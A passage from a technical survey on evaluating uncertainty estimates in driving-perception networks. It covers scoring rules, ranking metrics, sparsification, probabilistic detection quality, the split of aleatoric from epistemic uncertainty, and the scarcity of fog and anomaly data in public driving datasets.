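Researchers can also evaluate a network after training with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score when the network outputs the true probabilities. The two common rules for classification are the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and lower is better for both. If a pixel either shows a pedestrian (*y* = 1) or doesn't (*y* = 0) and the network outputs a pedestrian probability *p*, the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². With more classes, it is the sum of the squared differences for all of them. The NLL is −log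 of the probability the network gave to the true class.

Suppose 70% of all pixels with a certain appearance show a pedestrian. A network could output various probabilities for them, with these average scores:

| Stated probability | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

Both scores are best at 0.7. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why this holds for any true share *q*. The average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals

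(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The network's output affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score.

The constant confidence that produced a perfect ECE also doesn't get the best Brier score. Suppose a network is always right on half of the pixels and right 60% of the time on the other half. Confidences of 1 and 0.6 give an ECE of zero, and so does a confidence of 0.8 everywhere. With "this pixel is right" as the event, the Brier score is 0.12 for the first set of confidences and 0.16, which is worse, for the second.

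The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), makes it hard to compare scores between kinds of weather. It is 0.09 when *q* is 0.9 and 0.21 when *q* is 0.7. If fog makes a scene more ambiguous, the Brier score gets worse even for a network whose probabilities are exactly right, so a worse score in fog doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimate has failed. Even on the same images, a more accurate network can score better than one that is better calibrated.

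The NLL has no upper limit. If the network gives a pixel's true class a probability of 0.7, the pixel adds 0.36 to the total. At a probability of one in a million, it adds 13.8, about 39 times as much. Such a large penalty is suitable when the network has practically ruled out a pedestrian who is there, but a few mislabelled pixels can raise the total just as much.

Researchers can score distances and box coordinates with the NLL too, using the Gaussian loss from the previous section. Harakeh and Waslander found that this loss penalises a *σ* that is too small more severely than one that is too large, and that detectors trained with it tended to output wide distributions even for accurate boxes. They proposed the energy score instead. It draws random values from the predicted distribution, takes their average distance from the truth, and subtracts half of their average distance from one another.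 Both scores are proper, but they disagree about imperfect estimates. These values are calculated for a distance estimate that is wrong by 10 m:

| Predicted *σ* | NLL | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 50 | 9.4 |
| 10 m | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 100 m | 4.6 | 23.8 |

A *σ* of 10 m scores best of the three on both measures. The overconfident estimate has the worst NLL, and the vague one has the worst energy score. Detectors that Harakeh and Waslander trained with the energy score gave better calibrated and less vague estimates, which makes this score attractive for training. For judging a finished network in a car, the NLL seems more relevant because it penalizes overconfidence heavily.

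### Ranking errors and ranking unknown objects

Other scores test only whether uncertainty puts pixels in the right order. For example, two wrong pixels might have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.6, and four correct ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Here the wrong pixels are the positive cases, and there are eight pairs of one wrong and one correct pixel. The wrong pixel has the higher uncertainty in seven of them, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

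FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the positive cases, which here are the wrong pixels. There are only two, so the threshold has to catch both and can be no higher than 0.6. At 0.6 it also flags the right pixel at 0.7, which is one of four right pixels, so FPR95 is 25%.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are positive. In the ranking, precision is 1/1 at the first wrong pixel and 2/3 at the second, which gives an average of 0.83. If every right pixel occurred 100 times, AUROC and FPR95 would stay the same, but the second wrong pixel would come after 100 right ones. Its precision would be 2/102, and AUPR would drop to 0.51. AUPR values are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of positive cases. In a test by Franchi and colleagues on rendered scenes with unknown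 objects, an ordinary segmentation network had an AUROC of 0.86 and an AUPR of about 0.26. A random ranking has an AUPR equal to the share of positive cases, so 0.26 can be a poor result on one test set and a good one on another.

Researchers use these scores for two tasks, finding the network's own mistakes and finding unknown objects. A false positive means something different in each. When Vu and colleagues test for mistakes, a positive case is a correctly labelled pixel, so FPR95 is the share of wrongly labelled pixels that go undetected when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones. When they test for unknown objects, a positive case is a pixel on such an object, so FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that set off a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of the unknown-object pixels.

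Swapping the positive and negative cases leaves AUROC unchanged but can change AUPR greatly. One network in Vu and colleagues' competition had an AUPR of 99.5% with correct pixels as the positive cases and 41.2% with wrong ones, from the same confidences on the same images. The first figure is high mostly because the great majority of pixels were right.

Success at one job does not imply success at the other. The mask classifier from the previous section gave far fewer false alarms than a linear layer in the search for unknown objects. In the search for its own mistakes, it let 63.6% of wrong pixels pass, compared with 37.6% for the linear layer. Across all public entries to the competition, the combined score for known classes and the combined score for unknown objects had a correlation of −0.05. (The competition's overall ranking, the BRAVO index, merges the two.)

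The conflict arises partly at object borders, where entropy is high. This causes false alarms in a search for unknown objects, but it also helps to find pixels where the network has confused two known classes.

Accuracy itself affects how hard the mistakes are to find. The competition entry with DINOv2 encoders came in four sizes, and Vu and colleagues give these results for known classes, in per cent:

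| Encoder | mIoU | AUPR for wrong pixels | AUROC | Wrong pixels that pass (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.5 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.3 |
| Base | 71.7 | 43.3 | 92.3 | 40.3 |
| Large | 75.9 | 41.2 | 92.3 | 37.8 |
| Giant | 77.6 | 39.3 | 92.3 | 37.6 |

Larger networks score worse on AUPR for recognising their own errors, but better on FPR95 and about the same on AUROC. The entrants suggest that AUPR may fall because accurate networks make fewer errors, which are then harder to pick out, and the other two metrics fit that explanation. Comparing AUPR between networks of different accuracy can therefore favour the one that makes more mistakes.

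### From a ranking to a warning

A ranking score doesn't change if every confidence is halved, because the order remains the same. A network can therefore have good ranking scores and still be badly calibrated, although Vu and colleagues call their ranking scores measures of calibration. Of the twelve networks they compared for known classes, the one with the best AUROC (92.5%) and the best FPR95 (34.7%) had an ECE of 52.7 percentage points. Since it also labelled most pixels correctly, its confidence must have been far too low. A planner that used those confidences as probabilities would brake almost constantly. Engineers could probably correct them with a rescaling fitted on labelled images, but a rescaling that preserves the order can't improve a poor ranking.

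Planners need a threshold, and ranking scores don't provide one. AUROC and AUPR average over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. FPR95 refers to a single threshold, but researchers find it afterwards from the labels of the test images, while engineers have to fix a car's threshold before the drive. A threshold chosen on clear days will produce more false alarms than the published FPR95 for foggy images suggests if fog raises the scores of ordinary road, and it will catch fewer than 95% of the pixels of unknown objects if fog lowers their scores.

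Even a good FPR95 can leave many false alarms because an image has so many pixels. An image of 1024 × 2048 pixels has about 2.1 million, so at an FPR95 of 10%, about 210,000 harmless pixels are flagged. If the image also contains an unknown object of 2,000 pixels, the threshold flags 1,900 of them, and fewer than 1% of all flagged pixels belong to the object. The severity of the problem depends on where the false alarms are. Thin lines along kerbs and rooftops are easy to filter out, but a solid patch in the middle of the lane looks like an obstacle.

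### Removing the doubtful pixels of a depth map

A distance estimate is seldom simply right or wrong, so researchers usually use sparsification to test whether its uncertainty ranks errors correctly. They remove the pixels with the highest uncertainty, measure the average error of the rest, and repeat until few pixels are left. If the uncertainty is informative, the average error falls as they remove pixels.

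In *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow*, Ilg, Cicek and colleagues (2018) studied networks that estimate how each pixel moves between two images. Removing the 20% most uncertain pixels halved the average error of one network. This reduction alone can't be used to rank methods, because each network makes different errors and some leave more to gain from removing pixels. The researchers therefore plotted the average error as pixels were removed, first in order of estimated uncertainty and then in the ideal order, largest error first. They subtracted the second curve from the first and measured the area under the difference. This area under the sparsification error (AUSE) is zero for a perfect ranking.

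Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020), in *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, applied AUSE to depth and added a comparison with removing pixels in random order, which on average leaves the mean error unchanged. The area between the random curve and the method's curve is the area under the random gain (AURG). A higher AURG is better, and a negative one means that the uncertainty estimate orders pixels worse than random.

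Take five pixels with errors of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, and suppose that the network's uncertainty puts them in the order 4, 10, 3, 1, 2. These are the average errors of the remaining pixels:

| Pixels removed | Network's order | Ideal order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 m | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 1 | 4.0 m | 2.5 m | 4.0 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 4.0 m |
| 4 | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |

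The network's curve is on average 0.5 m above the ideal curve and 1.3 m below the random one, so AUSE is 0.5 m and AURG is 1.3 m. Published values aren't always on the same scale. For example, *CUAHN-VIO* (2022) reports the sum of all points on the curve instead of their average.

AURG can be negative on real driving images. Poggi and colleagues tested networks that had learned depth without measured distances, either from the video of one camera or from pairs of images taken side by side. The better of two uncertainty methods under one kind of training was the worse under the other. With video training, an ensemble had an AURG of −0.74 and MC dropout had 0.94, while with paired images the ensemble had 0.96 and MC dropout had −2.17. Poggi and colleagues think the ensemble did badly with video because a single moving camera doesn't reveal the absolute scale of a scene.

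An uncertainty estimate's score can also depend on how researchers measure the error. Root mean square error (RMSE) is in metres and gives large errors extra weight, while relative error divides each error by the true distance. In moderately bad simulated weather, a deep ensemble tested by Franchi and colleagues had an AURG of 3.16 for RMSE and −0.01 for relative error. Ordering pixels by its uncertainty was therefore much better than a random order for RMSE, but slightly worse for relative error. The difference is probably due to distance. An error of 5 m on a building 80 m away is large in metres but only 6%, while an error of 1 m on a pedestrian 5 m away is 20%. An estimate that mainly marks distant pixels as uncertain can get a good AURG for RMSE without flagging the error on the pedestrian.

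Neither AUSE nor AURG depends on the size of the uncertainty. *CUAHN-VIO* points out that estimates that are far too low and far too high can have the same sparsification curve. Dividing every *σ* by ten, for example, would not change the order in which pixels are removed. *MonoProb* (2023) adds that both scores compare pixels only within an image. An estimate that orders the pixels of every image perfectly has an AUSE of zero, even if its *σ* is no larger in dense fog than on a clear day. This is a serious gap if a planner uses the uncertainty to determine when to slow down.

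*MonoProb* therefore proposes two further scores that measure how well the uncertainty predicts the size of the error. *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis, 2025) adds a calibration error for distances. A simpler check is to count how often the true value lies within one *σ* of the estimate, which should be about 68% of the time for a normal distribution. Ranking scores are still common. *U2Flow* (2026), for example, uses AUSE and Spearman's rank correlation, which also depends only on order.

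### Scores per object

Any score that averages over pixels gives more weight to near objects than to distant ones. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 34,000 pixels at a distance of 10 m and 340 at 100 m. Suppose a test image contains one unknown object of that size at 10 m and five at 100 m. A method that flags only the near object catches 95% of the unknown-object pixels but one of the six objects.

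Scores per object avoid this. Researchers join neighbouring flagged pixels into regions, match these with the real objects, and count the objects found, the objects missed and the false regions. The F1 score combines the counts:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)

With one object found, five missed and four false regions, F1 is 2/11, or 0.18. The score depends on how much of an object a region must cover for the object to count as found, and on whether researchers discard very small regions. Discarding them removes small false alarms, but it can also remove a distant pedestrian.

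Object detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which uses class confidence only to rank the boxes and ignores uncertainty in their edges. In *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) proposed probability-based detection quality (PDQ), which scores both class confidence and edge uncertainty. It applies to detectors that predict a mean and a variance for the position of each box corner. These determine the probability *P* that a pixel lies inside the box.

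For a detection and the real object it might match, label quality *Q_L* is the probability that the detector gave to the true class. Spatial quality is

*Q_S* = exp(−(*L_F* + *L_B*))

The foreground loss *L_F* is the average of −log *P* over the object's pixels. The background loss *L_B* is the sum of −log(1 − *P*) over the detection's pixels outside the true box, divided by the number of pixels in the object. An ordinary detector gives no variances, so Hall and colleagues set *P* to almost 1 inside its box and to 10⁻¹⁴ outside. If such a box misses a tenth of a pedestrian's pixels, *L_F* is about 3.2 and *Q_S* is at most 0.04. A detector that gave those pixels a probability of 0.5 could reach a *Q_S* of 0.93.

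The score for a pair is √(*Q_S* · *Q_L*). An algorithm matches detections with objects to maximize the total score, and PDQ is that total divided by the combined number of matched pairs, missed objects and false detections. Suppose an image has three pedestrians, and two have matching boxes with pair scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If the detector misses the third and also outputs a box around a bush, PDQ is 1.4/4, or 0.35.

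Hall and colleagues tested a range of detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs. Those without variances had a spatial quality between 5% and 18%, because they output exact box edges that were slightly wrong. When the team derived variances for one of these detectors from its overlapping candidate boxes, its PDQ rose from 11.9% to 28.4%, but its mean average precision fell from 37.4% to 35.5%.

They describe PDQ as free of arbitrary thresholds, which is true of the matching. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) objects that users still have to choose a minimum confidence and discard all boxes below it. Hall and colleagues' own results show how much this matters. For one detector, lowering the minimum from 0.5 to 0.05 had these effects:

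| Minimum confidence | Mean average precision | PDQ | False detections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.4% | 11.9% | 20,444 | 12,258 |
| 0.05 | 39.0% | 4.4% | 130,009 | 6,859 |

Mean average precision improved slightly even though the number of false detections rose sixfold, which supports Hall and colleagues' argument that this metric hides false detections. PDQ fell by almost two thirds, even though the detector missed 5,399 fewer objects. PDQ counts a missed object and a false detection equally, but a car maker may well consider a missed pedestrian much worse.

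PDQ can also be gamed, because it is not a proper scoring rule. Harakeh and Waslander compared predicted boxes with the same variance that were too small or too large on every side. A box 15 pixels too small had a spatial quality of 51.9%, and one 14 pixels too large had 50.0%, although the larger box was closer to the truth and better by both NLL and energy score. A developer could therefore raise PDQ by shrinking boxes. *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019) describes simple post-processing steps that improved an existing detector's PDQ, and states that they aren't meant to solve the underlying problem.

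The 2020 review adds that PDQ works only for boxes in the image and can't easily be extended to three-dimensional boxes, which a planner needs to locate road users. Proper scoring rules do extend to three dimensions, but they can't score missed objects, which have no predicted distribution, so researchers have to count these separately. Harakeh and Waslander leave missed objects out of their evaluation.

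## Theory and laboratory tests of separating the sources of uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can score well on calibration and ranking without indicating why an output is doubtful. A planner that should respond differently to fog and to an unknown animal needs separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble's variance formula for distances already has a term for each, and researchers usually split the entropy of class predictions into the same two parts.

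### Splitting the entropy

Suppose that an ensemble has *M* members, that member *m* outputs the class probabilities *pₘ* for a pixel, and that *p*\* is the average of these outputs. Then

*H*(*p*\*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*pₘ*) + *I*

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric. The remainder *I*, the mutual information between the class and the choice of member, counts as epistemic. It is zero if all members output the same probabilities, and it grows as they disagree. The formula also works for repeated runs with dropout. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this is the standard split in OOD detection.

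Suppose, for example, that an ensemble of four networks classifies two pixels as either car or road. On the first pixel, all four networks give each class a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each member's prediction then have an entropy of one bit, using base-2 logarithms, so *I* is zero and the whole bit counts as aleatoric. On the second pixel, two networks give "car" a probability of 1 and the other two give "road" a probability of 1. The average is again 50/50, with an entropy of one bit, but each member's entropy is zero, so the whole bit counts as epistemic. If two networks instead gave "car" a probability of 0.9 and the other two gave it 0.1, 0.47 bits would be aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

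The formula sorts uncertainty by whether the members agree, not by its cause. Four networks trained only on clear-day images might all output 50/50 for a pale shape in fog. The formula would count this uncertainty as aleatoric, even if training on foggy images would have removed it. If all four were certain that the shape was road, both terms would be zero, even if the networks were wrong.

The aleatoric and epistemic terms also limit each other, because their sum has a maximum. With two classes the maximum is one bit, so a pixel with a full bit of aleatoric uncertainty can't have any epistemic uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limitation. It matters for cases such as an unknown animal in dense fog, which should score high on both. With 19 classes the maximum rises to 4.2 bits, but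 the terms still limit each other when the total is near it.

When uncertainty is low, the difficulty comes from the small number of networks in the ensemble. Suppose that four of five networks are certain that a pixel shows road, and the fifth gives "car" a 10% chance. All the doubt comes from one network disagreeing with the others, yet the formula assigns 0.094 bits to the aleatoric term and only 0.048 to the epistemic one. No other set of five predictions with the same total uncertainty has a larger epistemic share. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) proved this for two classes in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* and conjectured that it holds for more. The restriction affects pixels with an aleatoric term of up to 1/*M* bits for *M* networks, or 0.2 bits for five.

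Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall into this range. When Christensen and colleagues increased the size of their image classifiers from 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty shrank to about 20%, although the networks became better at detecting unknown classes. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share again. If a car maker switched to a larger network, the epistemic estimates could therefore fall even if the network still failed to recognise the same things, and a threshold set for the old network would no longer be valid.

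Some recent work replaces or refines the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) replaces mutual information with variances, on the grounds that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. For each class, the aleatoric part is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the members, and the epistemic part is the variance of *p* between members. The first example pixel then has an aleatoric part of 0.25 and an epistemic part of 0, and the second has the reverse, so the conclusions about both pixels stay the same. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides the epistemic term among the classes. In a car, that could show whether the networks disagree about "person" or only about grass and bushes. Both proposals still depend on disagreement between members.

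### Is bad weather aleatoric?

Franchi and colleagues based their rendered dataset on the hypothesis that unfamiliar weather causes aleatoric uncertainty and unfamiliar objects cause epistemic uncertainty. This hypothesis is hard to reconcile with their own definitions, which relate aleatoric uncertainty to randomness in the world and the sensors, and epistemic uncertainty to the limited size of the training set. Their training images contain no fog, rain or snow, so all three are new to the network at test time. In their supplement, they attribute the resulting uncertainty to a lack of variety in the training data and state that more training data would reduce it, which is the usual mark of epistemic uncertainty.

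The supplement still classes uncertainty from fog as aleatoric. It uses "aleatoric" for test images from the training distribution or a shifted version of it, and "epistemic" for images far from that distribution, such as those with objects of unknown classes. Foggy street scenes count as a shifted version, so the label is consistent with this convention. But the convention no longer separates uncertainty that training can fix from uncertainty that it can't, and engineers need that distinction to decide which images to collect.

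Under the usual definitions, the case for calling uncertainty from weather aleatoric is strongest in dense fog. A distant pedestrian can then differ from the background by less than one brightness step, and if the camera rounds that difference away, no training can recover it.

Light fog is the strongest case for treating the uncertainty as epistemic. At 600 m visibility, a pedestrian's coat that differs from the wall behind it by 100 steps on a clear day still differs by 78 steps at a distance of 50 m, far more than the sensor noise on an ordinary day. If a network misses the pedestrian, the likely reason is that it was not trained on streets with slightly washed-out colours. In Panwar and colleagues' simulator, retraining on fog recovered about nine tenths of the lost detection score even at 50 m visibility, though only for vehicles.

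Both readings can be right within one image, and the visibility marks a rough boundary between them. At that distance, the coat differs from the wall by only 5 steps. Suitable training should help with objects well inside this range but cannot help with objects far beyond it. Contrast also matters, since a grey coat that differs from the wall by only 20 steps on a clear day differs by just one step at the same range. It therefore makes little sense to assign a whole type of weather to one kind of uncertainty.

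Researchers who study image classification also disagree about which kind of uncertainty altered images cause. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested epistemic estimates on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated fog, snow and other effects. They thus treated artificial fog as a source of epistemic uncertainty, the opposite of Franchi and colleagues' choice. De Jong and colleagues excluded such alterations from their main tests. They argue that a network may have learned from its training images that blurred things are ambiguous, so an altered image can raise both kinds of uncertainty at once.

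### Laboratory tests

A fair test of separation must change one source of uncertainty and leave the other alone. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) did this in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using the curve *x* sin *x* with added random noise that grew with *x*. They trained small networks on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and tested them on points between 10 and 15. Beyond 10, a perfect aleatoric estimate would keep growing with the noise, and the epistemic estimate should rise because there are no training data.

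An ensemble of five networks failed the aleatoric part of this test because its estimate stayed constant beyond 10, whereas a single ordinary network with a variance output continued the upward trend. The ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low outside the training range with the usual Gaussian loss, but rose as it should with a modified version, *β*-NLL. The modification is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs and multiplies the loss by a power of the predicted variance. In the tested version, an error at a *σ* of 10 has a tenth of the influence it would have at a *σ* of 1, compared with a hundredth under the usual loss.

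Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also trained networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces that ten people had labelled. Flipout, a method that adds random perturbations to a network's weights, gave zero epistemic uncertainty for all five of the most ambiguous test photographs. They consider ensembles the best method overall, but they based much of this comparison on examining graphs and a handful of faces by eye.

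The benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues is much larger, covering 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per image, which allows the entropy split. For these, the researchers computed the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

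Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rare in ImageNet's training set and so less familiar to the network. Mucsányi and colleagues compared disagreement among human labellers with a network's epistemic estimate to put this unavoidable part at no more than 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas. Noise in an estimate generally lowers a correlation, so the true figure could be higher.

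De Jong and colleagues reject the correlation as a test because two perfect estimates must rise and fall together if the true uncertainties do so in a set of images. *Not Just How Much, But Where* agrees and calls the benchmark's finding consistent with well-calibrated networks. The objection is logically sound, but it only removes evidence of failure. It doesn't show that the networks separate the two uncertainties, since an estimator that reported the total uncertainty twice would also produce a perfect correlation.

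To find out which is the case, de Jong and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. Less data should raise the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged. In the second, they shuffled a growing share of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. They then correlated each estimate with the network's error rate. The table gives the absolute values of these correlations for three ensembles with the entropy split.

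| Change and estimate | Ideal | ImageNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data: epistemic | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Less data: aleatoric | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| More wrong labels: aleatoric | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| More wrong labels: epistemic | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved almost exactly as it should. The aleatoric estimate failed in all three cases because it changed with the amount of training data. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained from scratch, it was lower when there was less training data.

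The error score is the average distance of the four correlations from their ideal values. An estimator that reported the total uncertainty for both sources could score 0.5, because two correlations would match their ideals and two would be completely wrong. Across two image datasets, one of wine measurements and one of brain signals, the entropy split averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how the researchers obtained the multiple predictions. Kendall and Gal's approach, which predicts a variance for each logit, averaged between 0.51 and 0.73, so it was no better than not separating the sources.

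The pretrained ensemble scored 0.55. Its three networks all started from the same ImageNet weights and gave very small epistemic estimates, presumably because their predictions differed little. This result matters for driving because many perception networks now start from a pretrained encoder. It may also explain part of the dispute, since Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet.

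De Jong and colleagues also tested unknown classes by removing one class at a time from the training data and checking whether each estimate could detect it afterwards. The aleatoric estimate should have done no better than chance, which is an AUROC of about 0.5. For ensembles with the entropy split, it averaged 0.743 over the four datasets, almost the same as the epistemic estimate's 0.741.

### From single labels to street scenes

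These experiments classify a whole image or a row of measurements, whereas a driving network labels about two million pixels per image. The laboratory test closest to driving is in *ValUES* (2024), where Kahl, Lüth and colleagues trained segmentation networks on street scenes from the video game GTA5. To create ambiguity, they added a second version of five classes, including road, car and person, and randomly switched labels to it a third of the time. To create unfamiliarity, they tested the networks on Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs.

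Here the separation partly worked. The epistemic estimates distinguished the real photographs from the game images and were unaffected by the switched labels, and the aleatoric estimates were mostly unaffected by the change from game to photograph. But the aleatoric estimates only partly detected the switched labels, because most methods assigned too much uncertainty to object borders. On lung scans, where the ambiguity was real disagreement between doctors, the epistemic estimates often captured that disagreement as well. Kahl and colleagues conclude that separation works on simulated data but not necessarily on real data.

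They also criticise the experiment in which Kendall and Gal tested a network trained on street scenes with indoor images. The experiment compared average scores between datasets, which doesn't show how well the score distinguishes individual images, and by their account it used total entropy as the epistemic measure. The large rise Kendall and Gal found is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the sources of uncertainty can be separated.

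The results for street scenes are encouraging, but fog differs from both changes in this test. Switched labels are equally likely on near and distant cars, whereas fog hides the distant ones. Fog also brings ambiguity and unfamiliarity together, while the experiment introduced them separately. None of these laboratory studies varied fog density over a scene with known distances, which would directly test whether the aleatoric estimate rises with distance and the epistemic estimate falls after training on fog.

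A simpler approach is to check whether more training data reduces the uncertainty. *Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts* (2022) reports that average entropy on Cityscapes stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 with training sets of different sizes, and concludes that little of the uncertainty was epistemic. However, this check detects only the uncertainty that more images of the same kind would reduce. Cityscapes shows streets by day in fair weather, so adding more such images would not reduce a network's epistemic uncertainty about dense fog.

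The limits of the entropy formula carry over to driving because they follow from arithmetic and apply to every pixel. They may matter more there, since a segmentation network's predictions are nearly certain for most of the road, buildings and sky, and a small ensemble can't register a large epistemic share in those areas. The specific correlations of 0.78 and above don't carry over, because border pixels make up much of the uncertain area in a street scene and could raise or lower the correlation without affecting whether the network can distinguish fog from an unknown object such as a moose. De Jong and colleagues add that their own test measures averages over a dataset, and that good averages don't guarantee a correct split for an individual image. This matters for driving because a planner has to act on individual objects.

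The most consistent finding is that the aleatoric estimate depends on the training data. It stayed constant beyond the training range in the curve experiment, and it changed with the size of the training set in all three ensembles in the table. A network has to learn how noisy its inputs are, just as it learns the classes, so there is little reason to trust its aleatoric estimate in fog if it has never trained on fog.

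### What a designer loses

De Jong and colleagues use two photographs to illustrate why it is useful to separate the sources of uncertainty. The system should ask a human when an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, and take another picture when the object is hidden. A moving car seldom has time to ask anyone, but it can get a better picture of a foggy road by slowing down. If the network can recognise objects only within 15 m, a car that reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 31 km/h, so it can keep driving at that speed. If there is an unknown object in its lane, the car must steer around it or brake, whatever the object turns out to be.

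A planner that mistakes a moose for a patch of poor visibility may slow down and wait for a clearer view, using up the distance it needs to steer around the animal. If it mistakes fog for an unknown object, it may brake hard on an empty road and risk a collision from behind.

If only the total uncertainty is known, the cautious policy is to treat every doubtful region in the lane as an obstacle. This protects whatever is ahead, but the car may hardly be able to drive in fog. Engineers also can't use the total to decide what data to collect, because it doesn't distinguish pedestrians at 20 m in fog, where more labelled images help, from those at 100 m, where they don't.

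Designers could measure visibility separately and combine it with a detector for unknown objects, instead of getting both estimates from one formula. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend a similar split. They paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, a distance score in feature space, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at recognising altered images, but they had tuned it on alterations of exactly that strength, and its advantage disappeared when the alterations were one level stronger. A detector tuned on light fog could similarly lose its advantage in thicker fog.

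## What public driving datasets contain and leave out

Public driving datasets contain few foggy images. Researchers need these images to teach a network what fog does to a pedestrian's outline, and they need labelled ones to check the network's uncertainty estimates.

KITTI and Cityscapes, two of the earliest and most influential driving datasets, include no bad weather or darkness, according to *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024). *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that KITTI was recorded in only one German city, Karlsruhe, and only on sunny days. Researchers still use both datasets. *CD-Buffer* (2026), for example, trains object detectors on them and then adds simulated fog and rain to the datasets' test images.

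Later datasets are more varied. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos uploaded by drivers in the United States. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded in Boston and Singapore. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contains photographs of Swiss roads taken specifically in fog, rain, snow and darkness. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian, 2026) covers drives on four routes in each of six weather and light conditions.

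The table combines counts from these papers with comparisons by Franchi and colleagues (the sets with unknown objects), Panwar and colleagues (Waymo Open and Seeing Through Fog) and Sakaridis and colleagues (the four small sets from Foggy Driving to Dark Zurich). "Some" means the condition occurs but the sources give no count, and a dash means they report none.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Unknown objects |
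|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 14,999 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cityscapes | 5,000 | – | – | – | – | – |
| BDD100K, boxes | 100,000 | some | some | some | about 40,000 | – |
| BDD100K, segmentation | 10,000 | 23 | 213 | 765 | 345 | – |
| nuScenes | 40,000 | – | 7,760 | – | 4,640 | – |
| Waymo Open | 230,000 | – | some | – | some | – |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | 101 | – | – | – | – |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
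| Nighttime Driving | 50 | – | – | – | 50 | – |
| Dark Zurich | 201 | – | – | – | 201 | – |
| Seeing Through Fog | about 13,000 | some | – | some | some | – |
| ACDC | 5,509 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,006 | – |
| MUSES | 2,500 | 583 | 584 | 583 | 1,000 | – |
| Gohari and colleagues | 750 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | – |
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | – | – | – | – | 9 classes |
| Fishyscapes | 373 | – | – | – | – | 2 classes |
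| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | – | – | some | some | 1 class |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | – | – | some | – | 1 class |
| BDD Anomaly | 810 | some | some | some | some | 2 classes |

The earlier segmentation datasets that Sakaridis and colleagues list for comparison contain 174 foggy photographs in total. ACDC and MUSES have since added almost 1,600. nuScenes has many images taken in rain and at night, but they don't help with segmentation because their only labels are boxes around road users.

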